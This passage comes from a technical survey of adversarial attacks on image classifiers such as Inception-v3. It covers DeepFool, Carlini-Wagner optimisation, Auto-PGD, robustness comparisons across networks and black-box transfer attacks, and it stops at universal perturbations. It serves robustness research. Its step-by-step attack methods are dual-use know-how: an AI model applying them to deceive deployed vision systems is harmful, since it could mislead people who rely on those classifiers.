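On GoogLeNet, an earlier Inception network, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM used one perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.08.

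At each step, DeepFool moves toward the boundary that appears nearest, and it stops as soon as it crosses one, so it can miss a closer adversarial example in another direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception-v3, DeepFool's changes had an average ℓ2 length of 0.91, nearly three times the 0.32 of their own attack.

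### Carlini and Wagner's optimisation

Carlini and Wagner choose a target class t and minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

The function f is zero or less only when the network outputs t, and the constant c sets how much reaching the target counts against keeping the change small. Szegedy and colleagues had already used an objective of this form in 2013, with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, as f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions and found cross-entropy the worst. Their final choice depends on the logits Z:

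f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

The margin loss measures how far the highest-scoring other class leads the target class. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target's score equals the highest other score. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation for random targets was 3.47 with the margin loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy.

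The two terms of the objective need to stay in balance throughout the search, which is difficult with a loss based on probabilities. Near the original image, the average slope of the cross-entropy-based function was about one millionth, and at the closest adversarial example it was one half. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the size of the change has little effect on the search. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one constant can work throughout.

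The attack has four parts:

1. Write each colour value as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and search over u. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the search needs no clipping.
2. For a fixed c, minimise the objective with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps when they compared loss functions.
3. Raise c if the search fails to reach the target and lower it if the search succeeds, halving the interval each time. In the same comparison, they did this 20 times.
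4. Round the values to whole grey levels. If rounding undoes the attack, repair the image by changing one value at a time.

In the two-value example with B as the target, f equals s when s is positive and zero otherwise. For small c, the best change is δ = −(c/2)·(2, −1), which lowers the score to 5 − 2.5c. At c = 1 the score is still 2.5, so the attack fails. At c = 4 the attack succeeds with δ = (−2, 1), the same change that DeepFool found before its slight overshoot. The search over c converges to 2, the smallest value that works.

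An ℓ∞ version needs a different objective because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change while another grows past it, then goes back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ and lower τ by 10% each time all changes are below it. Another version is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until the attack fails. For an untargeted attack on Inception-v3, changing an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels was enough.

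The table gives the average changes for 1,000 images that Inception-v3 labelled correctly. Carlini and Wagner measure distances on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ figures here are their values times 255.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 length | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 length | 0.91 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ in grey levels | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
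| Iterated FGSM, ℓ∞ in grey levels | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ in grey levels | 1.0 | 16.3 (2% success) | never succeeded |

Iterated FGSM reached 99% of the random targets and 98% of the least likely ones. Carlini and Wagner's attacks and DeepFool always succeeded.

The iterated least-likely attack left 23.3% accuracy at ε = 2, but an average change of about one grey level is enough to give every image some wrong label. The robust accuracy of undefended Inception-v3 at ε = 2 must therefore be close to zero.

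Carlini and Wagner also report that they could give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each colour value, which raises an even value by one and lowers an odd value by one. Nobody could see such a change. The attacker has even less freedom than with a budget of one grey level, since each value can move in only one direction. However, the average of 1.5 grey levels for random targets means that many images needed more than a one-level change. In their introduction, they more cautiously call the lowest-bit result "one extreme example". For chosen labels, the result probably holds for only some images and targets.

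The attack's main weakness is that it is slow. It typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ℓ2 attacks, though still no more than a few minutes per image. It can also get stuck in a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner start it from several random points.

### A second measurement on Inception-v3

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and iterated FGSM on Inception-v3 to check CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness without an attack. They used 100 images with random target classes, and every attack succeeded. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.595 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and an average ℓ∞ norm of 0.012 with iterated FGSM.

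In their tables, the largest possible ℓ∞ change is 1, so the colour values span a range of width 1 and the conversion factor is again 255. The ℓ∞ figure is then about 3.1 grey levels. The ℓ2 figure is a total length of about 152 grey levels across 268,203 values. Spread evenly, it would change each value by only 0.29 grey levels, which rounding to whole levels would remove. Changing about 23,000 of the values, or 9%, by one grey level each would give the same ℓ2 length.

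The ℓ∞ figure probably overstates the change needed. Weng and colleagues tried only eight budgets for iterated FGSM, the smallest being 0.01 (2.6 grey levels) and 0.025 (6.4). An average of 0.012 suggests that the attack succeeded on well over 80 of the 100 images at the smallest budget, and it would presumably have succeeded on some of them with an even smaller budget. Carlini and Wagner's average of 1.5 grey levels for random targets supports this.

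Each attack also did well only in the norm it was built for. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack made changes with an average ℓ∞ size of 5.4 grey levels, and iterated FGSM made changes with an average ℓ2 length of 2.26, almost four times as long as necessary.

### Step sizes that adapt

PGD's result depends on its step size, which the user has to guess. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that a fixed step may never settle on a maximum, that extra iterations are often wasted because the loss soon levels off, and that PGD doesn't react when it stops making progress. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, needs only the number of iterations:

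1. Start with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed set. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous move, as momentum.
2. Check progress at fixed points, which for 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step was not halved at that check.
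4. After each halving, return to the best point found so far.

The long first phase explores the allowed set, and the later ones refine the best point. Croce and Hein also replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's lead, as in a logit margin. Dividing by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ makes the loss independent of the overall scale of the logits, so very large logits alone can't make its gradients vanish.

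On 43 networks with defences, the new loss, DLR, strengthened attacks more than Auto-PGD's new step rule did. The best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest harmful change found by any of them. For ℓ∞ changes on four ImageNet networks, including an undefended ResNet-50, a version of Auto-PGD that tries several target classes came first with 99.2%. No attack with a fixed step size came first in any category, but the basic iterative method scored 98% when given about 1,000 steps and a search for the best budget. The weak results of 2016 were therefore due more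 to the small number of steps than to the method. On CIFAR-10, FGSM scored only 63% and DeepFool 47%. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack, which needs far more passes than the limit allowed, scored 62.5%.

Auto-PGD is still the usual choice for testing defences, mostly as part of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes the cross-entropy and DLR versions of Auto-PGD as the two most powerful white-box attacks in that set. To save computing time, the paper cut Auto-PGD from 100 steps to 40 and made other changes, and it estimates that together these made the reported accuracies about 0.5% too high. *CARD* reports results for AutoAttack, FGSM, PGD and a 20-step attack on Carlini and Wagner's margin.

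*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, lists several attacks that use Adam's adaptive steps and one, WITCHcraft, that improves on PGD just by choosing step sizes at random. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) gives each colour value its own step size, based on its accumulated gradients, instead of moving every value by the same amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign. The method is mainly meant to produce adversarial examples that also fool other networks.

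A good attack algorithm can still give misleading results if its code is poor or its settings are wrong. In the same ℓ∞ test on ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues measured a score of 97% for one library's version of Auto-PGD, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39% for the original code, which used cross-entropy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which reviews these results, advises researchers to check an attack's code before using it to judge a network.

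## How Inception-v3 compares with other undefended networks

Changes averaging one to three grey levels are enough to make Inception-v3 output a wrong label, even one chosen by the attacker. Other networks trained without a defence also fail under changes that are invisible or barely visible. Which network appears most robust depends on the attack and on how researchers measure the result.

### Eighteen networks in seven families

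*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks published between 2012 and 2017. The team picked 1,000 validation images at random and attacked each network on those it classified correctly. They used iterated FGSM to measure ℓ∞ changes and Carlini and Wagner's attack to measure ℓ2 changes, with a binary search over each attack's main setting to find the smallest change that worked. The main results are for randomly chosen target classes. Nearly every attack succeeded on every network, so the team compared the average size of the changes, which they call the distortion.

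Six of the tested networks form a frontier. A network is on the frontier if no other tested network is both more accurate and harder to fool.

| Family | Networks | Clean accuracy | Weights (millions) | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 56.9% | 60 | AlexNet |
| VGG | 2 | 71.1–71.5% | 138–144 | VGG-16, VGG-19 |
| Inception | 5 | 69.8–80.4% | 7–56 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
| ResNet | 3 | 75.6–77.8% | 26–61 | ResNet-v2-152 |
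| DenseNet | 3 | 74.9–77.6% | 8–29 | none |
| MobileNet | 3 | 41.5–70.9% | 0.5–4 | none |
| NASNet | 1 | 82.7% | 89 | NASNet |

AlexNet was the hardest to fool, and NASNet, the most accurate, was the easiest of the six networks on the frontier. Networks of the same family gave similar results despite large differences in size, so Su and colleagues conclude that design affects robustness more than the number of weights does. Within the Inception, ResNet and DenseNet families, deeper networks needed slightly larger ℓ∞ changes. Adversarial examples made on the VGG networks transferred best to the other networks.

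Inception-v3, with 78.0% accuracy, is not on the frontier, so at least one of the six frontier networks must have been both more accurate and harder to fool. Only Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet are more accurate, so at least one of them was harder to fool than Inception-v3. The other four frontier networks, ResNet-v2-152, both VGG networks and AlexNet, were harder to fool than either of those two, because less accurate networks on a frontier are harder to fool. Inception-v3 was therefore easier to fool than all four.

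Ranking the networks by attack success rate at a fixed setting would have been misleading. When Su and colleagues required the target class's logit to lead by 40, the attack almost never succeeded on one of the MobileNets, although that network was among the easiest to fool. The range of logits differs between networks, so a lead of 40 is much harder to reach on some than on others.

### The fitted law

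Su and colleagues fitted a curve to the six frontier networks:

ℓ∞ distortion = [2.9·ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

The distortion is on the 0 to 1 scale, and 1 − accuracy is the error rate. For an accuracy of 78%, the error is 0.22 and its natural logarithm is −1.514. The bracket is 6.2 − 2.9 × 1.514 = 1.81, which gives a distortion of 0.018, or about 4.6 grey levels. The same calculation gives 9.6 grey levels for AlexNet, 6.5 for VGG-16 and 2.8 for NASNet. Halving the error always lowers the distortion by 2.9·ln 2 × 10⁻², or about 5 grey levels.

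The figure of 4.6 is probably too high for Inception-v3, because the formula describes the networks that are hardest to fool at each accuracy. In tests by Carlini and Wagner and by Weng and colleagues, iterated FGSM needed only about 3 grey levels for random targets.

The formula also can't hold for much more accurate networks. It gives a distortion of zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, and the corresponding formula for ℓ2 changes does so at about 85%, which several newer networks have passed. A distortion of zero is impossible because the network would have to mislabel images it labels correctly, without any change to them.

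### Does accuracy cost robustness?

Su and colleagues conclude that designers sacrificed robustness by pursuing accuracy alone. The fitted curve is weak evidence for this, because a frontier slopes downwards by construction. If one frontier network is more accurate than another, it must be easier to fool, or the other would not be on the frontier. Eighteen networks whose accuracy and robustness were unrelated would usually produce a falling frontier too. The curve measures how steep the frontier is, but it can't establish that higher accuracy reduces robustness.

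The networks off the frontier don't fit the claim well. One MobileNet has an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, yet it was among the easiest to fool on every measure. Another has an accuracy of only 41.5% and was still easier to fool than AlexNet.

The choice of images could also have favoured the less accurate networks. AlexNet was tested on the roughly 57% of images that it labels correctly, presumably the easier ones, while NASNet was tested on about 83%. Su and colleagues checked for this by repeating the attacks on the 327 images that all 18 networks label correctly. The frontier still fell, and more steeply, with 4.3 and 8.5 replacing 2.9 and 6.2 in the formula. (Their supplement prints the same ℓ∞ formula for a different test, where the target is the least likely class, so one of the two may be a copying error.) So the choice of images doesn't seem to explain the result.

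Su and colleagues suggest that accurate networks must be sensitive to fine details, for example to tell similar dog breeds apart, and that attackers can exploit this sensitivity. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Even if the trade-off is real, all six networks are weak against attack. The formula gives them values of about 3 to 10 grey levels, around the sizes at which people begin to notice a change. These values are for random target classes, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label generally needs a smaller change.

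### An earlier study with the opposite result

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, found that more accurate networks were harder to fool. They compared AlexNet, two VGG networks, two copies of GoogLeNet (the first Inception network) and three ResNets, using 10,000 training images, ten per class, that all eight networks labelled correctly.

For each image, they computed a single direction and moved along it until the label changed. They tried three ways of choosing the direction:

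- the signs of the slopes, as in FGSM
- the slopes themselves, so that values with steeper slopes change more
- a direction that raises the score of the most similar class and lowers that of the correct one.

They measured the changes with the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and a perceptual score from *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016). This score first aligns the altered image with the original, so that a slight shift or rotation counts for little, and then compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions.

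On all these measures, the changes were generally larger for more accurate networks. In one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest change to any value was 1 grey level for VGG-16, 3 for GoogLeNet, 5 for ResNet-50 and 9 for ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues believe that more accurate networks learn features that separate the classes better.

The two studies tested many of the same designs but ranked VGG and ResNet in opposite orders, probably mostly because their methods differed. One possible reason is the choice of target label. Rozsa and colleagues looked for any wrong label, or the most similar one. A less accurate network may score its second choice almost as high as its first, so a small change to the image is enough to switch them. Su and colleagues used a random target, which is usually an unrelated class, and ranking networks by the distance to that class may give a different order.

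The two studies also searched for adversarial images differently. Searching along a straight path overstates the change needed to fool a network if the gradient shifts along the way, so a network with more strongly curved boundaries can look more robust than it is. This may explain only part of the reversal, since on Inception-v3 a single step of the best length did about as well as an iterated attack when any wrong label counted as success. The use of training images may also have mattered, since newer networks may fit those images with wider margins. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is still unclear.

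### Newer networks

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 networks with FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255. Each network's score is the geometric mean of two ratios, its accuracy under each attack divided by its clean accuracy. Inception-v3 scored 0.16, but its accuracy under PGD alone could be much lower. For example, a network that kept 40% of its correct labels under FGSM and only 6.4% under PGD would also score √(0.40 × 0.064) = 0.16.

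The newer designs include ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. CLIP and SigLIP 2 were trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2 on images without labels.

| Undefended network | Clean accuracy | Score at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.04 |
| VGG-16 | 72% | 0.02 |
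| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.03 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77% | 0.08 |
| Inception-v3 | 77% | 0.16 |
| Inception-v4 | 80% | 0.08 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80% | 0.15 |
| NASNet | 83% | 0.19 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84% | 0.12 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 81% | 0.18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76% | 0.32 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B data | 75% | 0.01 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 82% | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, large, fine-tuned | 87% | 0.32 |

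AlexNet and VGG now rank near the bottom, with NASNet well above them, roughly the reverse of the 2018 order. Across all 326 networks, the more accurate ones tend to score higher on this test (rank correlation +0.44), which contradicts a general rule that higher accuracy reduces robustness.

Most of the higher scores for undefended networks disappear under a stronger attack. When Hesse and colleagues ran AutoAttack, nearly all of these networks scored below 0.1. They preferred the weaker FGSM and PGD attacks for ranking networks because the scores under AutoAttack were too close together, but AutoAttack is the better test of whether a network resists attack. They probably ran it with a budget smaller than 8/255, since adversarially trained networks scored higher under it (0.68) than under FGSM and PGD (0.52).

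Large-scale pretraining doesn't make networks robust either. Under AutoAttack, models trained on images and captions averaged 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the corresponding standard networks. Networks pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned scored 0.24 under the weaker attacks, compared with 0.16 for their standard counterparts, but both groups scored 0.07 under AutoAttack. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested CLIP models with two of AutoAttack's attacks at only 2/255 and found that they needed a specially trained image encoder to withstand them.

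Larger models and models trained on more data are better at resisting some visible changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with geometric masks, added objects, blur and similar alterations. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13-point fall in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3-point fall. The largest DINOv2 model did best, with an attack success rate of 10.3%. None of the alterations were computed from the model's gradients, so the results are weak evidence of how well these models resist small gradient-based changes.

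### Separating architecture from other causes

Input size complicates comparisons between designs. Su and colleagues adjusted for it by dividing each ℓ2 length by the number of pixels, d. This overcorrects, because the ℓ2 length of an even change grows only with √d. After the division, the value for a change of one grey level everywhere is 25% lower at Inception-v3's 299 by 299 pixels than at 224 by 224. The ℓ∞ results showed the same trend and do not need adjusting for input size.

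Input size may also affect how well an attack works. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, which could favour networks with larger inputs. Rozsa and colleagues avoided differences in input size by briefly retraining AlexNet on 224-pixel images, the size their other networks used.

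Comparing networks at a single perturbation budget can also hide differences between them. At a large budget, a strong attack reduces the accuracy of all undefended networks to nearly zero, even if some would withstand smaller changes. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) therefore recommends curves that show accuracy over a range of budgets.

A different training recipe can change a design's score more than most changes of design do. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.03 in Hesse and colleagues' test, while copies trained with three newer recipes scored 0.34, 0.49 and 0.55, with longer training giving higher scores. For 19 designs, the longest recipe raised the average score from 0.12 to 0.47 under FGSM and PGD, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. The recipe probably makes the gradients harder for simple attacks to use, so Hesse and colleagues'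 suggestion that it moves the boundaries further from the images is doubtful. The two CLIP models in the table also share a design, yet one scored 0.32 and the other 0.01.

The effect of architecture alone looks small. Hesse and colleagues matched 46 convolutional networks with transformers of similar size. Average robustness was 0.20 for the transformers and 0.11 for the convolutional networks, but the difference was not statistically significant. (Their table repeats these two figures for AutoAttack, which looks like a copying error.) A 2021 study by Bai and colleagues controlled the training more closely. According to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), it trained ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar capacity with the same recipe, and their robustness under PGD and AutoAttack was indistinguishable.

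Training on attacked images affects robustness far more than any of these design choices. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L keeps 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

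## Attacks without access to the weights

An attacker who doesn't have Inception-v3's weights can't compute its gradient, but can still attack it in two ways. The first is to create adversarial images using a surrogate model, whose weights the attacker does have, and rely on the same images fooling the target. This requires no queries to the target, but it often fails when the attacker wants one particular label. The second is to send the target many slightly different images and infer from its outputs which changes help. This can produce almost any chosen label, but it takes thousands to millions of queries.

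### From one copy of Inception-v3 to another

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four networks: two copies of Inception-v3 that started from different random weights, a third with a different nonlinearity, and the later Inception-v4. They altered 1,000 test images on one network with a budget of 16 grey levels. They kept the images that this network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and counted how many of these another network also mislabelled. The last column below is for an attacker who uses all 1,000 images instead of selecting them this way.

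| Attack made on the first copy | Fools the second copy | Fools Inception-v4 | Second copy's error on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Iterated, away from the right class | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 13% | 9% | 32% |

The iterated least-likely attack fooled the network it was computed on for more than 99% of the images, but it transferred to other networks least often. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, but they did not test this. Iteration can't be the whole explanation, because the two iterated attacks differ only in their loss, yet one transfers more than three times as often as the other.

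FGSM's advantage over the first iterated attack almost disappears in the last column because the iterated attack fools the surrogate on more images. Inception-v3 mislabels about 22% of unaltered images, so the least-likely attack added only about 10 percentage points to reach the 32% in the bottom row.

Larger budgets improve transfer attacks much more than white-box attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16 grey levels, the number of images that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the second copy grew by more than 20%. This helps explain why transfer studies usually allow 16/255, even though people can often see such changes.

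Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks were the best choice for an attacker without access to the weights, and that the poor transfer of iterated attacks gave networks some indirect protection. Later iterated attacks have overturned both conclusions.

### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, improved transfer by letting each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Their method, MI-FGSM, starts with g₀ = 0 and repeats

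gₙ₊₁ = μ·gₙ + ∇J(xₙ, y) / ‖∇J(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α·sign(gₙ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. It is usually 1, and with μ = 0 the method is plain iterated FGSM. The raw gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so the method divides each one by its ℓ1 norm to give them all the same total size. With T steps, the step size α is ε/T, so the perturbation never exceeds ε.

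Suppose an image has two values, the decay factor μ is 1, and the normalised gradients at three successive steps are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.6, −0.4). Plain iterated FGSM raises the second value once and then lowers it twice. With momentum, the attack follows the sign of the running sum of the gradients, which is (0.6, 0.4), then (1.3, 0.1), then (1.9, −0.3). The second value therefore still rises at step two and falls only at step three, because here the gradient has to stay reversed for two steps before the sum changes sign.

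Plain iteration and MI-FGSM both fooled Inception-v3 on every image when the images were made using that network. When Dong and colleagues tested the images on Inception-v4, plain iteration succeeded on 22.8%, FGSM on 28.2% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, plain iteration succeeded on 37.8% and MI-FGSM on 69.8%. The team won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS conference with MI-FGSM. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), MI-FGSM's success rate levels off as the number of steps grows, while that of plain iteration falls.

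Dong and colleagues argue that momentum carries the image past poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss, where plain iteration gets stuck. Momentum may also help by making the final change larger, since larger changes transfer better. With T steps of size ε/T, a colour value moves by the full ε only if every step goes in the same direction. Momentum makes reversals rarer, so the final change is probably larger on average.

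The method has a theoretical weakness. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* notes that an attack that uses only signs may never converge to the highest loss, even on simple convex problems. A Nesterov variant looks ahead (*A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, 2023), computing the gradient at the point where the momentum is about to take the image. In a later comparison on Inception-v3, it was only 1.5 points ahead of MI-FGSM.

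### Resizing, shifting and averaging

If attacks overfit to the surrogate, more varied images should reduce the overfitting, as they do in ordinary training. The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image at random before each gradient computation and pads it back to a fixed size. Gradients from successive steps then don't consistently reinforce a change that works only when the pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's filters.

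The translation-invariant method (TIM) is designed to produce a change that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. It computes one gradient and smooths it with a Gaussian kernel. This approximates computing a gradient for each of many shifted copies, shifting the gradients back and averaging them, but takes less computation. The approximation works because a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted image, so each of these gradients is roughly the original gradient, displaced, and their average is close to a blurred version of the original.

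Other methods average gradients from points around the current image. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) corrects each gradient by the difference between the average gradient in the neighbourhood and the gradient at the point itself. The gradient relevance attack (GRA) averages several nearby gradients and reduces the step size for colour values whose gradient keeps changing sign between steps.

Several recent attacks look for flat regions, where the surrogate's loss stays high all around the adversarial image. Because the target's loss differs a little from the surrogate's, an image on a sharp peak of one may not be on a peak of the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) that a region can look flat close up and still have sharp changes nearby. Their attack combines two measures of flatness, one based on the loss and one on its gradient. With Inception-v3 as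 the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it fooled Inception-v4 on 95.2% of images and ResNet-50 on 89.9%.

### What the attacks achieve under one set of conditions

Wang and colleagues ran more than one hundred transfer attacks, all with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The untargeted attacks used 10 steps. The table shows the share of altered images that Inception-v3 and a vision transformer (ViT) mislabelled.

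| Attack made on ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| MI-FGSM with smoothed gradients (TIM) | 38.9% | 15.3% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing (DIM) | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 57.3% | 31.9% |
| GRA | 81.9% | 46.3% |
| MEF, which searches for flat regions | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS, which combines many transformations and random changes | 98.7% | 90.6% |

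These rates count every wrong label, including any the network would have given without an attack, so part of the 17.7% for iterated FGSM may not be due to transfer.

Smoothing the gradient barely helps against these two networks. It helps more against some defences, and raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against a system that cleans images with a diffusion model before classifying them.

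Some newer attacks do worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM's average success rate over thirteen networks and defences was 52.7%, while two methods published after it, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in other groups of attacks and attributed it to unfair comparisons. For example, several papers on image transformations compared their method with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker, and left out the best earlier transformations. A claim to beat the state of the art in this field is therefore weak evidence unless the comparison includes the strongest older methods.

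They also warn that some studies' figures come from images with fractional colour values, which an ordinary image file can't store, so attackers should save the image before testing it. Many recent attacks also compute far more gradients per step than MI-FGSM, so attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. An attack that uses 20 transformed copies at each of 10 steps needs 200 gradients, while MI-FGSM needs 10.

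*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that averages gradients over 20 copies of the image at each step. Each copy has its four corners moved at random, as if the viewer had changed position. Combined with a second kind of transformation, the attack fooled Inception-v3 with 98.5% of the adversarial images made using ResNet-50. More freedom to distort the image doesn't always improve the attack. Against one transformer, perspective changes had a 49.3% success rate, compared with 23.0% for elastic distortions, which can bend straight lines.

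The 98.5% doesn't belong in the table above because success rates can differ widely between tests, even with similar settings. MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 53.0% of the time in Liang and colleagues' test and 37.4% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test, although both used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and a budget of 16/255. This gap of about 16 points is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report. Image size may explain part of it, since Liang and colleagues kept the images at 299 by 299 pixels and Wang and colleagues shrank them to 224 by 224. Different trained copies of ResNet-50 may explain more of it.

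### Choosing the surrogate

Some networks make much better surrogates than others. Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of networks and found that the VGG networks were the best surrogates for every attack. They suggest that this is because VGG is a plain stack of convolutions, from which the later designs descend. Transfer can also be much more successful in one direction than the other. Examples made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but the reverse was rare.

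Among ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks, adversarial examples made with iterated FGSM transferred almost perfectly between networks of the same family but often poorly to other families. An attacker could therefore identify an unknown network's design by sending it examples made on several families and seeing which ones work. However, the main results for iterated FGSM use a budget of 0.3 on the study's 0 to 1 scale, or about 77 grey levels, which is far too large a change for people to overlook.

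Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred worst of the four that Su and colleagues compared. This is probably because it searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the altered image ends up just across the surrogate's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place. Requiring the surrogate to favor the wrong class by a larger margin improved transfer only slightly.

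The attacker can also use several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool one more. Dong and colleagues average the logits of K networks,

l(x) = w₁·l₁(x) + … + w_K·l_K(x)

with weights that add up to 1, and attack the cross-entropy loss of the result. This worked better than averaging the networks' probabilities or their losses. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled the vision transformer on 32.2% of images, compared with 14.5% for ResNet-50 alone. The gain was larger against Visformer, a transformer that also uses convolutions, where success rose from 26.2% to 67.5%. With Liang and colleagues' stronger attack, four surrogates raised success against their transformer from 64.5% to 80.1%.

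Stronger attacks make the choice of surrogate matter less when the target is another convolutional network. Depending on the surrogate, Liang and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 on 70.0% to 77.5% of images with simple random resizing and on 96.8% to 98.5% with their best attack.

An attacker who uses a surrogate needs no knowledge of the target's design, weights or training data. In these experiments, however, the surrogates and the target use the same 1,000 ImageNet classes and were generally trained on the same images. A company's own classifier may have different classes and training data, so attacks on it would probably succeed less often. The attacker also can't tell whether an image works without showing it to the target.

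### Chosen labels and changes that work on many images

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Two networks may both stop labeling an altered image as a dog but give it different new labels. Wang and colleagues allowed targeted attacks 300 steps instead of 10, and many still failed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, three attacks designed for targeted transfer produced the chosen label on Inception-v3 for 2.8%, 28.9% and 44.5% of images. The highest rate came from the Everywhere Attack.

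L2T learns which transformations to apply and was designed for untargeted attacks. When given a target class, it reached 79.4% on Inception-v3, and its average over all networks and defences was higher than the Everywhere Attack's. The review's results therefore don't support its description of the Everywhere Attack as the best of its group.

All the attacks so far compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that changes the classifier's label for most images when added to them. To build one, an attacker can go through a set of sample images, skipping those whose label the current δ already changes. For each of the others, the attacker finds the smallest extra change that flips the label, adds it to δ, and shrinks the result if needed to keep ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. After several passes, δ usually works on images outside the sample too.

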